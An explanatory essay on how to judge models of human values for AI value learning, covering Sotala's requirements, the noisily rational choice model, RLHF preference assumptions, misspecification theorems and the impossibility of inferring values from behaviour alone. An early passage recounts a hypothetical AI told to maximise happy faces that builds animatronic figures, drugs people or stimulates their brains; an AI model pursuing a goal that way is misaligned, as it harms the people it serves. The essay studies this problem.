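# Judging a model of human values: psychological realism, individual variation, testability and integration with other sciences

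## What a model of human values is, and four requirements for it

A model of human values describes what a person's values are and how they show in choices, judgements or feelings, precisely enough that someone could use it to find out what a given person values. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all produced candidate models for their own purposes. Around 2015, AI safety researchers began to want one for value learning, which means building an AI system that finds out what people value and acts on it.

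Programmers could in principle write the goals down instead. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares (2015) argued that this fails for any system powerful enough to find plans its makers never thought of. An instruction to cure cancer without harming the patient does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares also discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have it bring about as many of them as possible. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny animatronic figures that look happy. If the programmers forbid the figures, the system might drug people, and if they also forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each ban blocks one way of pursuing the goal but leaves the mistaken goal in place.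 Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares bases his alternative on image recognition. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a cat looks like on video, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples, and perhaps they can do the same with good and bad outcomes. However, a training set that marks happy people as good and suffering people as bad also fits the rule that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, which would again count the animatronics as good. So he suggests a system that contains a model of its operators, along with explicit rules for extracting their preferences from that model. Writing those rules requires a model of values, which states how the things a person does, says or feels bear on what she values.

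Watching people closely does not remove the need for a statement of what they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that many different values can produce the same behaviour, and that some never show in behaviour at all. Its example is a person who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to run from one. Copying people would avoid this problem, but *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post, notes that an AI trained to imitate people can at best match them. To do better on their behalf, it has to know what they were trying to achieve, including where they failed.

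### Preference, utility and reward

Three technical terms often replace the word "values". A commuter who can get to work by bicycle, bus or car can illustrate all three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "someone prefers X to Y". The commuter prefers the bicycle to the bus and the bus to the car. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent her preferences, and so would 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. Economists use gambles to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. If she is indifferent between the bus for certain and a coin toss between bicycle and car, the utility of the bus is exactly halfway between the other two.

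A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the modeller assumes that the person tries to maximise the total over time. Suppose the commuter's reward is minus 1 for every minute of travel and another minus 2 for every minute in the rain. On a dry day the 20-minute bicycle ride totals minus 20 and the 30-minute bus journey totals minus 30, so she cycles. On a wet day the ride totals minus 60, so she takes the bus. The same reward function accounts for both choices and can also be used to make a prediction about a route she has never tried.

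A person's preferences fit a utility function only if they are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known example of preferences that are not transitive. Each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but she prefers the unsweetened first cup to the sweetest. No utility function fits her preferences, because giving neighbouring cups equal utility would make all thousand equal.

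*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research literature, proposes a way to distinguish values, goals and preferences. Values are the most general and abstract of the three. People form goals by applying their values to a particular context, and their preferences are priorities among options, based on both their values and their goals. A commuter might value her health, adopt the goal of cycling to work, and so prefer the bicycle to the bus. Taking the bus in the rain doesn't mean she has stopped valuing her health. An observer who sees only that she cycles cannot tell whether she does it for her health, to save money or because she dislikes crowds.

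### Sotala's list

Before proposing what values are, Kaj Sotala, a researcher at Soares's institute, asked what a good definition would have to do. His November 2015 blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, lists eight properties. The most important was that a model be useful for building AI aligned with human interests, and he thought the other seven were arguably special cases of it. They included psychological realism, testability and integration with existing theories, but nothing about differences between people. He had limited his subject to the values of any single individual and left combining many people's values for later.

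Sotala revised the list for *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), a paper for a workshop at a 2016 AI conference. He explains in the acknowledgements that he added the evaluation sections after an anonymous reviewer noticed that the paper had none. He dropped the requirement that a model explain what role values play in driving behaviour, made general usefulness a heading for half the list instead of an item on it, and added two requirements, one of them individual variation. The list again had eight requirements, now divided into four about whether a model is correct and four about whether it helps with value learning.

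The first group begins with psychological realism. A model should be compatible with what is known about people's current values, and should at least not get the behaviour of "most typical test subjects" wrong. Sotala reasons that an agent that starts from a false picture of people cannot be expected to model their values correctly. The original target was the utility function, but psychologists had shown that people's choices do not fit a consistent one. The blog post introduces both realism and testability in response to that finding.

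Individual variation means that a model should be flexible enough to represent the full range of human psychology. For example, it should be able to represent accurately the values, and hence the behaviour, of both Western and non-Western people, and of both autistic and non-autistic people. This requirement is needed because psychologists tend to study typical individuals and average tendencies, whereas an AI that learns values should take account of everyone's.

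A testable model is specific enough to make clear predictions that someone can check. Vague models, in Sotala's words, are "useless for practical design work". Suppose a model holds that the commuter always does whatever she values most at that moment. Any journey she could make fits this model, so it can't be tested, and an engineer learns nothing from it about what to build. The requirement is hard to meet. Sotala scored two models in the paper, his own and one by Eren Sezener, and judged that neither was specific enough to make new predictions.

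Integration is the only requirement that Sotala states as a matter of degree. A model should fit, as far as possible, with existing knowledge in moral and evolutionary psychology, neuroscience, sociology, artificial intelligence, behavioural economics and related fields. In his view, a model that does so is more likely to be right, and one that cannot accommodate another field's findings about human values is probably missing something. But a clash might equally show that the other field is wrong, so integration counts most where that field's results are secure.

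The four requirements of usefulness concern what a value learner would have to do with the model. The model should cover every kind of value, including abstract ones such as autonomy, whose details may be unique to one person. It should also represent inner conflict. Sotala illustrates this with an experiment called Less Is More, in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand the rule, and so end up with two. Anyone who took their pointing as a preference would wrongly conclude that they want fewer treats.

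To be useful, a model should also allow for values that change, so that an AI could warn people about choices they will regret and would stop enforcing values they no longer hold. Finally, it should extend existing values to new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made that unworkable, so Congress and the Supreme Court treated the airways as public. Sotala thinks the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made a new kind of travel possible. A list of preferences without the reasons behind them could not have supported that judgement.

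The two groups overlap, since a correct model would probably be useful too. Sotala separates them because a model might be able to answer a value learner's questions in principle but be too burdensome to give the right answers in practice. The eight cases that follow concern the four requirements of correctness. These take priority because a convenient model of the wrong values is worse than no model, and because researchers can already use experiments, surveys and brain scans to check whether a model meets them, without needing a value learner.

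### Most people and everyone

The requirements for realism and individual variation are in tension as worded. Realism requires at least correct predictions for most typical test subjects, while individual variation requires a model to account for everyone's values. Sotala's blog post had a stricter realism requirement, that a model should make no predictions about human behaviour that evidence can show to be false. The 2016 version relaxes this to most typical subjects, while also extending the requirements to cover everyone else's values.

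This is no contradiction, because the weaker standard is only a minimum, but it matters which standard researchers use when they report that a model works. Suppose nineteen in twenty commuters find the noise of a crowded bus unpleasant and one finds it soothing. A model that treats noise as always bad would be right about nineteen of them, an excellent result in most psychology experiments. But an AI that acted on this model would get the twentieth person wrong every day, and its mistakes would not even out across the population because they would keep affecting her. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still fail completely for a minority, so testing for individual variation means looking at results for each group, and sometimes for each person.

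It is also unclear whether a model's content or only its form has to fit everyone. If a model specifies the content of values, such as a list of things all people care about, one person who lacks an item on the list is a counterexample. If it specifies only a form, with blanks to fill in for each person, it can easily accommodate that person, but the form alone predicts very little about anybody.

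### What alignment researchers mean by values

Ten years after Sotala's list, the field it was meant for still mostly lacks a definition of values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to work out what theory of value each one assumed. They started from four heavily cited papers and collected 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members then read each remaining paper against thirteen questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. The team added the question of whether a paper defines values after a first pass, because so few papers did.

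Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable. Preferences represented values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. Utility maximisation was an explicit or implicit part of the technical method in 87%, and 91% did not name a particular group of people whose values the AI should follow.

How far to trust these figures depends partly on the sample. The four starting papers all belong to the line of work behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Papers citing that work will naturally often mention preferences and rewards to maximise, and Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising for this reason. The two figures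 describe the most influential branch of alignment research well, but other branches less well.

The other weakness is that annotators often disagreed about what the papers said. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between annotators at about 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.22 on whether a paper defines value, partly because two readers who each answer "no" for four papers in five will agree about two times in three by chance, so their actual agreement of 75% is only a little better. Kappa is higher, but still modest, on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles (0.47), on utility maximisation (0.37) and on whose values a paper means (0.30). Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper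 treats values as static or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as static deserves little weight.

The finding about definitions still holds. Even if the readers disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and every disputed paper did define values, roughly two thirds of the sample would not define them.

A review with a different sample supports the same conclusion. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers, which they found by searching a general database of scientific literature up to November 2023 and following up references. Although their screening favoured papers that attempted to define value alignment, they found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", with values, goals and preferences used interchangeably. Only one person coded the papers, so agreement between coders can't be checked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that researchers rarely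 address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and gives InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, as an example. Annotators judged its answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training method then reduced their judgements to a single reward, which could not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste.

Some researchers would say that they do not need a definition of human values. One paper that Smart and colleagues quote assumes that its authors can align a superhuman research system well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are. Another describes its method as neutral between ethical outlooks as long as people supply enough feedback. Charlie Steiner made the point more carefully in a comment under Sotala's blog post. He argued that an AI that predicts human behaviour well will have to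 learn a lot about how people work, so it might find the structure of human values for itself. Researchers would then have to specify which parts of its large model of the world are the values.

Steiner's version is the stronger one, but it only reduces the problem. To say which part of a picture of a person is her values, as opposed to her habits, mistakes or cravings, we already need some view of what values are. Feedback does not supply that view either. Researchers who train on ratings and leave values undefined have in practice adopted a model in which values are whatever the raters' preferences reveal and one number can sum them up. InstructGPT's developers wrote that their procedure aligned the system with a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with any broader notion of human values. A model adopted by default can be right or wrong like any other, and Sotala's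 requirements apply to it too.

The first of the eight cases is the default, the noisily rational model, in which people choose better options more often but make random errors. This case mainly tests realism. Sezener's model is far more flexible and can represent almost any person, which makes it hard to test. Schwartz's theory of basic values and moral foundations theory come from psychology and have questionnaires, so researchers have been able to test them in many countries. The case of autistic and other neurodivergent people is not a model, but it shows what happens to models built on typical subjects. The search for a single value signal in the brain bears on integration, because many models of choice assume something like it. Sotala's own proposal, that values are concepts to which people have learned to attach feelings, is included because he wrote the requirements and his proposal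 should be judged by them. Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, predicts choices without any theory of values, which shows that accurate prediction is different from understanding. The last case is the view that values are standards people endorse, whether or not they live up to them, which raises doubts about how much evidence about behaviour can tell us about values.

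## People as noisily rational choosers

Under the noisily rational model, people usually pick the option they value most but sometimes make mistakes, and they make fewer when more is at stake. Economists, robotics researchers and developers of language models use it, often without arguing for it. Psychologists have spent decades documenting choices it predicts wrongly, so it is a good case for asking how much psychological realism matters.

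### The formula and its uses

The probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of beta times the option's utility:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

To get the probability that a person picks each option, the modeller calculates exp(β × utility) for every option and divides each result by the total. If an option's outcome is uncertain, the formula uses its expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. The rationality parameter, β, is zero or more. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. The model is also called Boltzmann rationality, a name that comes from an equation of the same form in statistical mechanics.

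With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

For a given beta, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on how much A's utility exceeds B's. With beta at 1, a person picks A 50% of the time when the gap is zero, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want to replace the model but give a fair account of its appeal. One justification, from information theory, is that among all the probability distributions over options that fit certain facts about observed behaviour, the model's distribution assumes the least beyond those facts. Another treats the chooser as someone who must spend effort to find the best option. The formula also applies to many kinds of evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust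 Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to model a person who demonstrates a task to a machine, compares two attempts at the task, or switches the machine off.

Language model developers use the two-option form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, when they train on human feedback. A reward model, which learns to predict the raters' preferences, gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If raters prefer one answer to another in 73% of comparisons, the scores should end up about 1 apart. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that direct preference optimisation, a newer method, uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Developers usually fix beta at one value for all raters and questions. That would be harmless if beta really were constant, because it would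 only set the unit of the scores.

### What an 80% choice implies

Suppose someone gets the same offer every Friday, $20 now or $30 in a month, and takes the $20 on 80% of Fridays, so her odds of taking it are 4 to 1. The formula sets these odds equal to exp(β × gap), so the gap in favour of the $20 is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, if β is 1, and about 0.69 if β is 2. Changing β changes the size of the gap but not its direction.

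Now suppose that on reflection she wants the $30. She is saving for a deposit on a flat, and every Saturday she regrets having spent the $20. More data does not correct the estimate, and after a thousand Fridays it settles even more firmly at 1.39. An AI that acts on it will take the $20 for her every week, including the one week in five when she would have held out for the $30.

A different assumption about her errors reverses the conclusion. Suppose that at the moment of choice, delay takes 2 units off the appeal of any later reward, although on reflection she doesn't think the delay matters. Her 80% choice rate then implies that she actually values the $30 more, by 0.61 units. Both models fit her Friday choices equally well.

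The formula can represent people who make many mistakes, but because beta is never negative, the best option always gets the highest probability. It therefore cannot represent someone who makes the same mistake more often than not. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2022 theorem that gives the exact limit. Even with unlimited data, an observer who assumes noisy rationality can reliably identify what would be best for a person only if that person takes the best action more often than any other.

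### Choices that do not fit

Short-sightedness is the clearest violation. Many people who take $20 today over $30 in a month would also take $30 in thirteen months over $20 in twelve, although the second choice is the first one delayed by a year. If they discounted the future at a steady rate, the extra year would shrink both rewards by the same proportion and their preference would not switch. They instead discount steeply over the near future and less steeply further off, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

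The French economist Maurice Allais described another violation in 1953. People first choose between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. The only difference between the choices is that the first adds an 89% chance of one million to both options, so the gap in expected utility is the same in each, whatever utilities people attach to the sums. Because the noisily rational model also assumes the same noise in both choices, it implies that if eight in ten people take the certain million, eight in ten will also take the 11% chance.

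The formula also predicts poorly when options resemble each other, because it assumes that the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available. A commuter might drive half the time and take a red bus the other half. If the bus company then paints half of its buses blue, she has three options of equal utility, and the formula predicts that she will choose each a third of the time. Her driving would fall from a half of her trips to a third, even though only the color of some buses has changed.

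### Preference as a black box

Sotala knew that people violate the axioms of utility theory and thought this was "far from being the most serious problem" with using preferences to define values. His main complaint is that a preference is a black box that maps the state of a person and the world to a decision without describing what happens in between. This helps economists, who can model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons, but for value learning the reasons are often what matters.

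Sotala gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. If the addict usually takes the drug, the formula gives the drug the higher utility. The second desire is about the first, and it cannot be listed as another option. The formula has the same problem with the three-year-olds who keep pointing at the larger tray and so receive the smaller one. If a child does this more than half the time, the formula gives two treats a higher utility than five. The experimenters did not record how the children felt, but Sotala thinks it safe to presume that the children were not pleased. He adds that the black box hides the difference between wanting something and liking it.

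A defender could answer that the modeller has described the children's options badly, because the child is choosing between two gestures and pointing at the bigger pile is hard to resist. That is surely right, but the defender has had to go beyond the choices themselves and add a fact about the child's psychology, in this case about impulse control.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the complaint further. They criticise the approach that dominates alignment research, in which preferences stand for values and rationality means satisfying those preferences as far as possible. Smart and colleagues borrow their word for it, "preferentist". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object to treating people's departures from the best choice as random noise, because the departures are systematic. For example, the wording of a question changes the answer, or a loss weighs more than an equal gain. They also object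 to representing preferences with a single number. Someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good, which no utility function can express. Reward functions also have trouble representing anything that stretches over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the modeller includes the relevant history in the description of each situation.

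Their deepest objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons. Those reasons involve concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. A preference alone shows which option a person ranks higher but not why, so it is a poor guide to what she would endorse in a new situation. In their proposed alternative, a person evaluates the options by each concept separately, weighs the evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. They also suggest treating apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and thought, which would give modellers a principle for predicting errors instead of a list of known ones.

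Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of the noisily rational model is more convincing than the three-stage model they propose to replace it. They describe their paper as intentionally broad, with brief arguments and no decisive case for any one thesis, and they do not test the three-stage model against people's choices. They also concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be more faithful but would give almost no guidance in a new case.

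### Friedman's defence

The American economist Milton Friedman published the best-known reply to complaints of this kind in 1953, the same year as Allais's choices. He argued that a theory does not need realistic assumptions. Someone can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the mathematics of angles and calculates at lightning speed, although nobody believes that he does. In the same way, Friedman thought, economists may treat firms as if they worked out how to maximise their returns. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, despite the air, but fails badly for a feather. Friedman concluded that an assumption should be judged by whether it is a good enough approximation "for the purpose in hand", and that the only way to find out is to check the predictions.

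By this standard, the noisily rational model is acceptable because it correctly predicts that the woman with the Friday offer takes the $20 four times in five, whether or not she calculates utilities. Choices like Allais's would be exceptions, like the feathers, and an economist who knows about them can use the model elsewhere. Half a century later, economists who wanted to keep brain data out of their discipline made a related argument for what they called "mindless economics".

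This argument works when the purpose is prediction. An economist who wants to know how many people will accept an offer can discard the utilities once the prediction is made. A value learner infers utilities from a person's choices and then uses them to act in situations where the person has made no choice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same distinction: the inferred preferences need to be the real ones if the aim is to learn what a person wants, but not if the aim is to copy an expert's skill. The two models of the Friday offer make identical predictions about Fridays but lead to opposite advice, so passing Friedman's test does not settle which of them to build into an AI.

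A more modest version of the defence is that every model of people is somewhat wrong, but a slightly wrong one may lead to only slightly wrong conclusions about their values. Researchers have tested this mathematically and in simulations.

### How much a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and had an observer infer their rewards. They used simulation because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. They started from the standard planning rule, which values a situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best situation reachable from it. They altered one part of the rule at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion, an exaggerated sense of control and several forms of short-sightedness. The main tests used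 twenty small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions.

When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the initial guess. In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a bigger, distant one. The observer concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one. Across the experiments, using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality did.

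An observer with the right model could even learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever he preferred, so the observer gave his true preferences a probability of about a quarter, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and the probability the observer gave his true preferences rose to about a half.

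Even an observer who knew what kind of bias a person had, but not its strength, often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results come from small artificial worlds and people with a single bias each, so they are weak evidence of how large the damage would be with real people, who have many biases at once.

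Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked the question more generally and proved two theorems with contrasting implications. The first covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the maximum possible.

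Hong and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an observer who records a single action. The person behaves just as the model assumes, except that if her values are of one extreme kind, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose something within a tiny range around the recorded action. If the range is narrow enough, her overall behaviour hardly changes, but the observer happens to have seen the one action that reveals her values and treats it as ordinary. The example is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the theorem places her unusual behaviour exactly where the data fall.

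The second theorem rules out such people by assuming a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less inclined to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make her more inclined to choose vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average difference between real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the difference is 0.01, the error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.01, the limit rises to 2, which may be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

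In their experiments, however, small errors in the model went with small errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated people on small grids who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control. It also held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad, for simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines push or were still learning the game. Ten real players gave the same result, though they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one program to imitate all ten together. As they moved the observer's model step by step from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. The result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and because they pooled the players, the experiment tested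 a model of a typical player rather than of each individual.

Skalse and Abate are less reassured, because Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two lists of numbers, and two reward functions can be close by this measure while ranking every course of action in opposite orders. They also object that the second theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and leaves open whether the smoothness condition usually holds. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action alike, and conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The experiments by Hong and colleagues show that this does not always happen, but an engineer who knows only that a model predicts behaviour well cannot tell whether the reward inferred from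 it is badly wrong.

### What newer work adds

Both sets of experiments observed someone performing a task, but researchers have since found similar problems in the comparisons used to train language models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways raters break the Bradley–Terry assumption. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Different raters may also want different things, and comparisons between pairs of answers cannot reveal which kinds of rater are in the mix. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which the choices favour one group of answers on balance but the fitted scores favour the other.

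Xing traces a similar reversal to attention. Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that few of them notice. The formula treats both cases as a small gap. Suppose A is the best of three answers, but its advantages are subtle, while B is obviously better than C. Raters might prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% and B to C 55%. The majority is right about each pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, say 100 times, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. B wins 104 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 102, so the model puts B first. Collecting more votes of the same kind will not change that.

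Xing also found that votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models, contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. No single score per model can represent these preferences. Inattention may not be the cause, since circles also arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities. In a separate set of visual judgements, some people's choices followed the real difference up to six times as sharply as others' did. A single beta for everyone therefore misrepresents individuals as well as psychology in general.

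People may also still be finding out what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. An observer who knows only that her choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing compared with always choosing the best genre can learn which genre is best for her, but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is than the others. If her choices instead settle into the noisily rational pattern, the observer can recover the sizes of the gaps between genres. So the size of an inferred gap, like the 1.39 of the Friday offer, comes from the assumed form of the errors, and it has no clear meaning if people do not err in that way.

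One proposed remedy is to make people's choices fit the model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to do this by training raters and by redesigning the screens on which they compare options. Some of these interventions worked, though one depended on showing people the true reward, which nobody has in practice. The resulting data are cleaner, but the choices of people trained to follow the model are not evidence that it described them correctly before the training.

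Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary beta instead. A language model judges how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and the more likely this is, the lower the beta for that choice. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these ratings with a fixed beta chose the unbiased answer about 1.7% of the time. With a varying beta the figure was 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for a model that had no such training. The method depends heavily on the judging model, and it brought almost no improvement for the four biases which that model recognised least well, at close to chance level.

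The same idea reverses the answer for the Friday offer. If the judge counts every choice of the $20 as biased, sets beta to 0.1 for those Fridays and leaves it at 1 for the others, the gap is about 1.3 in favour of the $30. The data haven't changed, so the reversal comes entirely from the judge's decision. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable when a question has a correct answer, as questions about probability do. It is weaker for the Friday offer, because someone with an overdue bill may have a good reason to take the $20.

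Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid assuming anything about how people choose. They train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It scores close to the best possible on an earlier test with biased simulated agents. However, the method needs examples in which someone already knows the true reward. Researchers can supply those for a robot arm reaching for an object, because they set the task themselves. For human values, someone would first have to determine what the people in the examples really wanted, which is impossible from behaviour alone because it does not separate a person's values from her biases.

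## A model that can fit anyone, and why behaviour cannot test it

The noisily rational model goes wrong because it allows people only one kind of mistake. One way to avoid this is to use a model that assumes almost nothing about people in advance. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposed a general framework of this sort for estimating a person's values from behaviour.

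As Sotala describes the framework, a person is an agent who acts to maximise the sum of her rewards, and her values are whatever computer program generates those rewards. An AI would work out how probable each possible program is, given everything the person has done and observed. It would start with a rule from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which roughly halves a program's starting probability for each extra binary digit of length.

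Because the reward program can be anything, the model can fit anyone's values, however unusual. The program can reward prayer, silence or collecting bus tickets, in any mixture and with any exceptions. It can also reward a person at every moment for whatever she does at that moment, which would fit every possible life. No record of behaviour could therefore count against the model, and Sotala judged it "too general to be accurately tested". He thought established theories could fill in the details of the reward program, but Sezener had not used any.

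The model does make forecasts. If a woman has drunk tea every morning for a year, most of the shortest programs that fit her record will reward tea tomorrow. But we could make the same forecast without rewards, by assuming that she follows some simple rule. So even a long run of correct forecasts would not be evidence that the program describes what she values.

### Three accounts of one smoker

Sezener still assumed that a person succeeds in maximising her rewards. A model that fitted real people would have to let their way of choosing vary too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine such a model in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what she does in every possible situation, so it reflects all her biases as well as her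 good sense. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce her policy. To set other difficulties aside, they suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up.

A man smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Perhaps he likes smoking and does whatever he values most. Perhaps he hates smoking and reliably does whatever he values least. Or perhaps he values nothing and smokes out of habit. An AI that believed he likes smoking would keep him supplied, one that believed he hates it would take the cigarettes away, and one that believed he values nothing would have no reason to do either.

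Watching the smoker for longer does not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit his new behaviour. If the price doubles and he cuts down to ten a day, we can say that he likes smoking but also likes having money. If we think he hates smoking and does what he values least, we can add that he also hates having money. If we think he smokes out of habit, we can say that his habit is to smoke ten a day when cigarettes are expensive.

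Two of these accounts sound absurd only because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any values. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

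The practical loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result a policy achieves. It implies that, whatever the AI does, the person might have a reward function for which the AI's regret is at least half the worst possible.

This problem differs from inferring the wrong values through a false model of choice. When Chan and colleagues gave their observer the correct model of a person's irrationality, the observer could infer the person's values well. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns how to find out which model is correct. Two models fitted the Friday offer and gave opposite advice, and the theorem implies that for any set of values, some model will fit the offer.

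### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff's rule is a precise version of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them.

In any correct account of the smoker, running the planner on the reward function produces his policy, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The three accounts above each add only a few lines to that program. The account of the man of habit adds an instruction to ignore rewards, which are all zero. The account of the man who likes smoking adds a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and an instruction to pick the highest reward. The account of the man who hates it adds a reward of −1 for whatever the policy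 prescribes and an instruction to pick the lowest reward. All three are therefore about as simple as any account can be.

A realistic account would be more detailed. It would have to specify how much he enjoys the cigarette after dinner, how much he wants to quit, how far he overrates his chances of quitting next month and how readily he gives in when he is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of that bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones. They prove that every account, including the true one, has an almost equally simple counterpart with the opposite values and the opposite planner.

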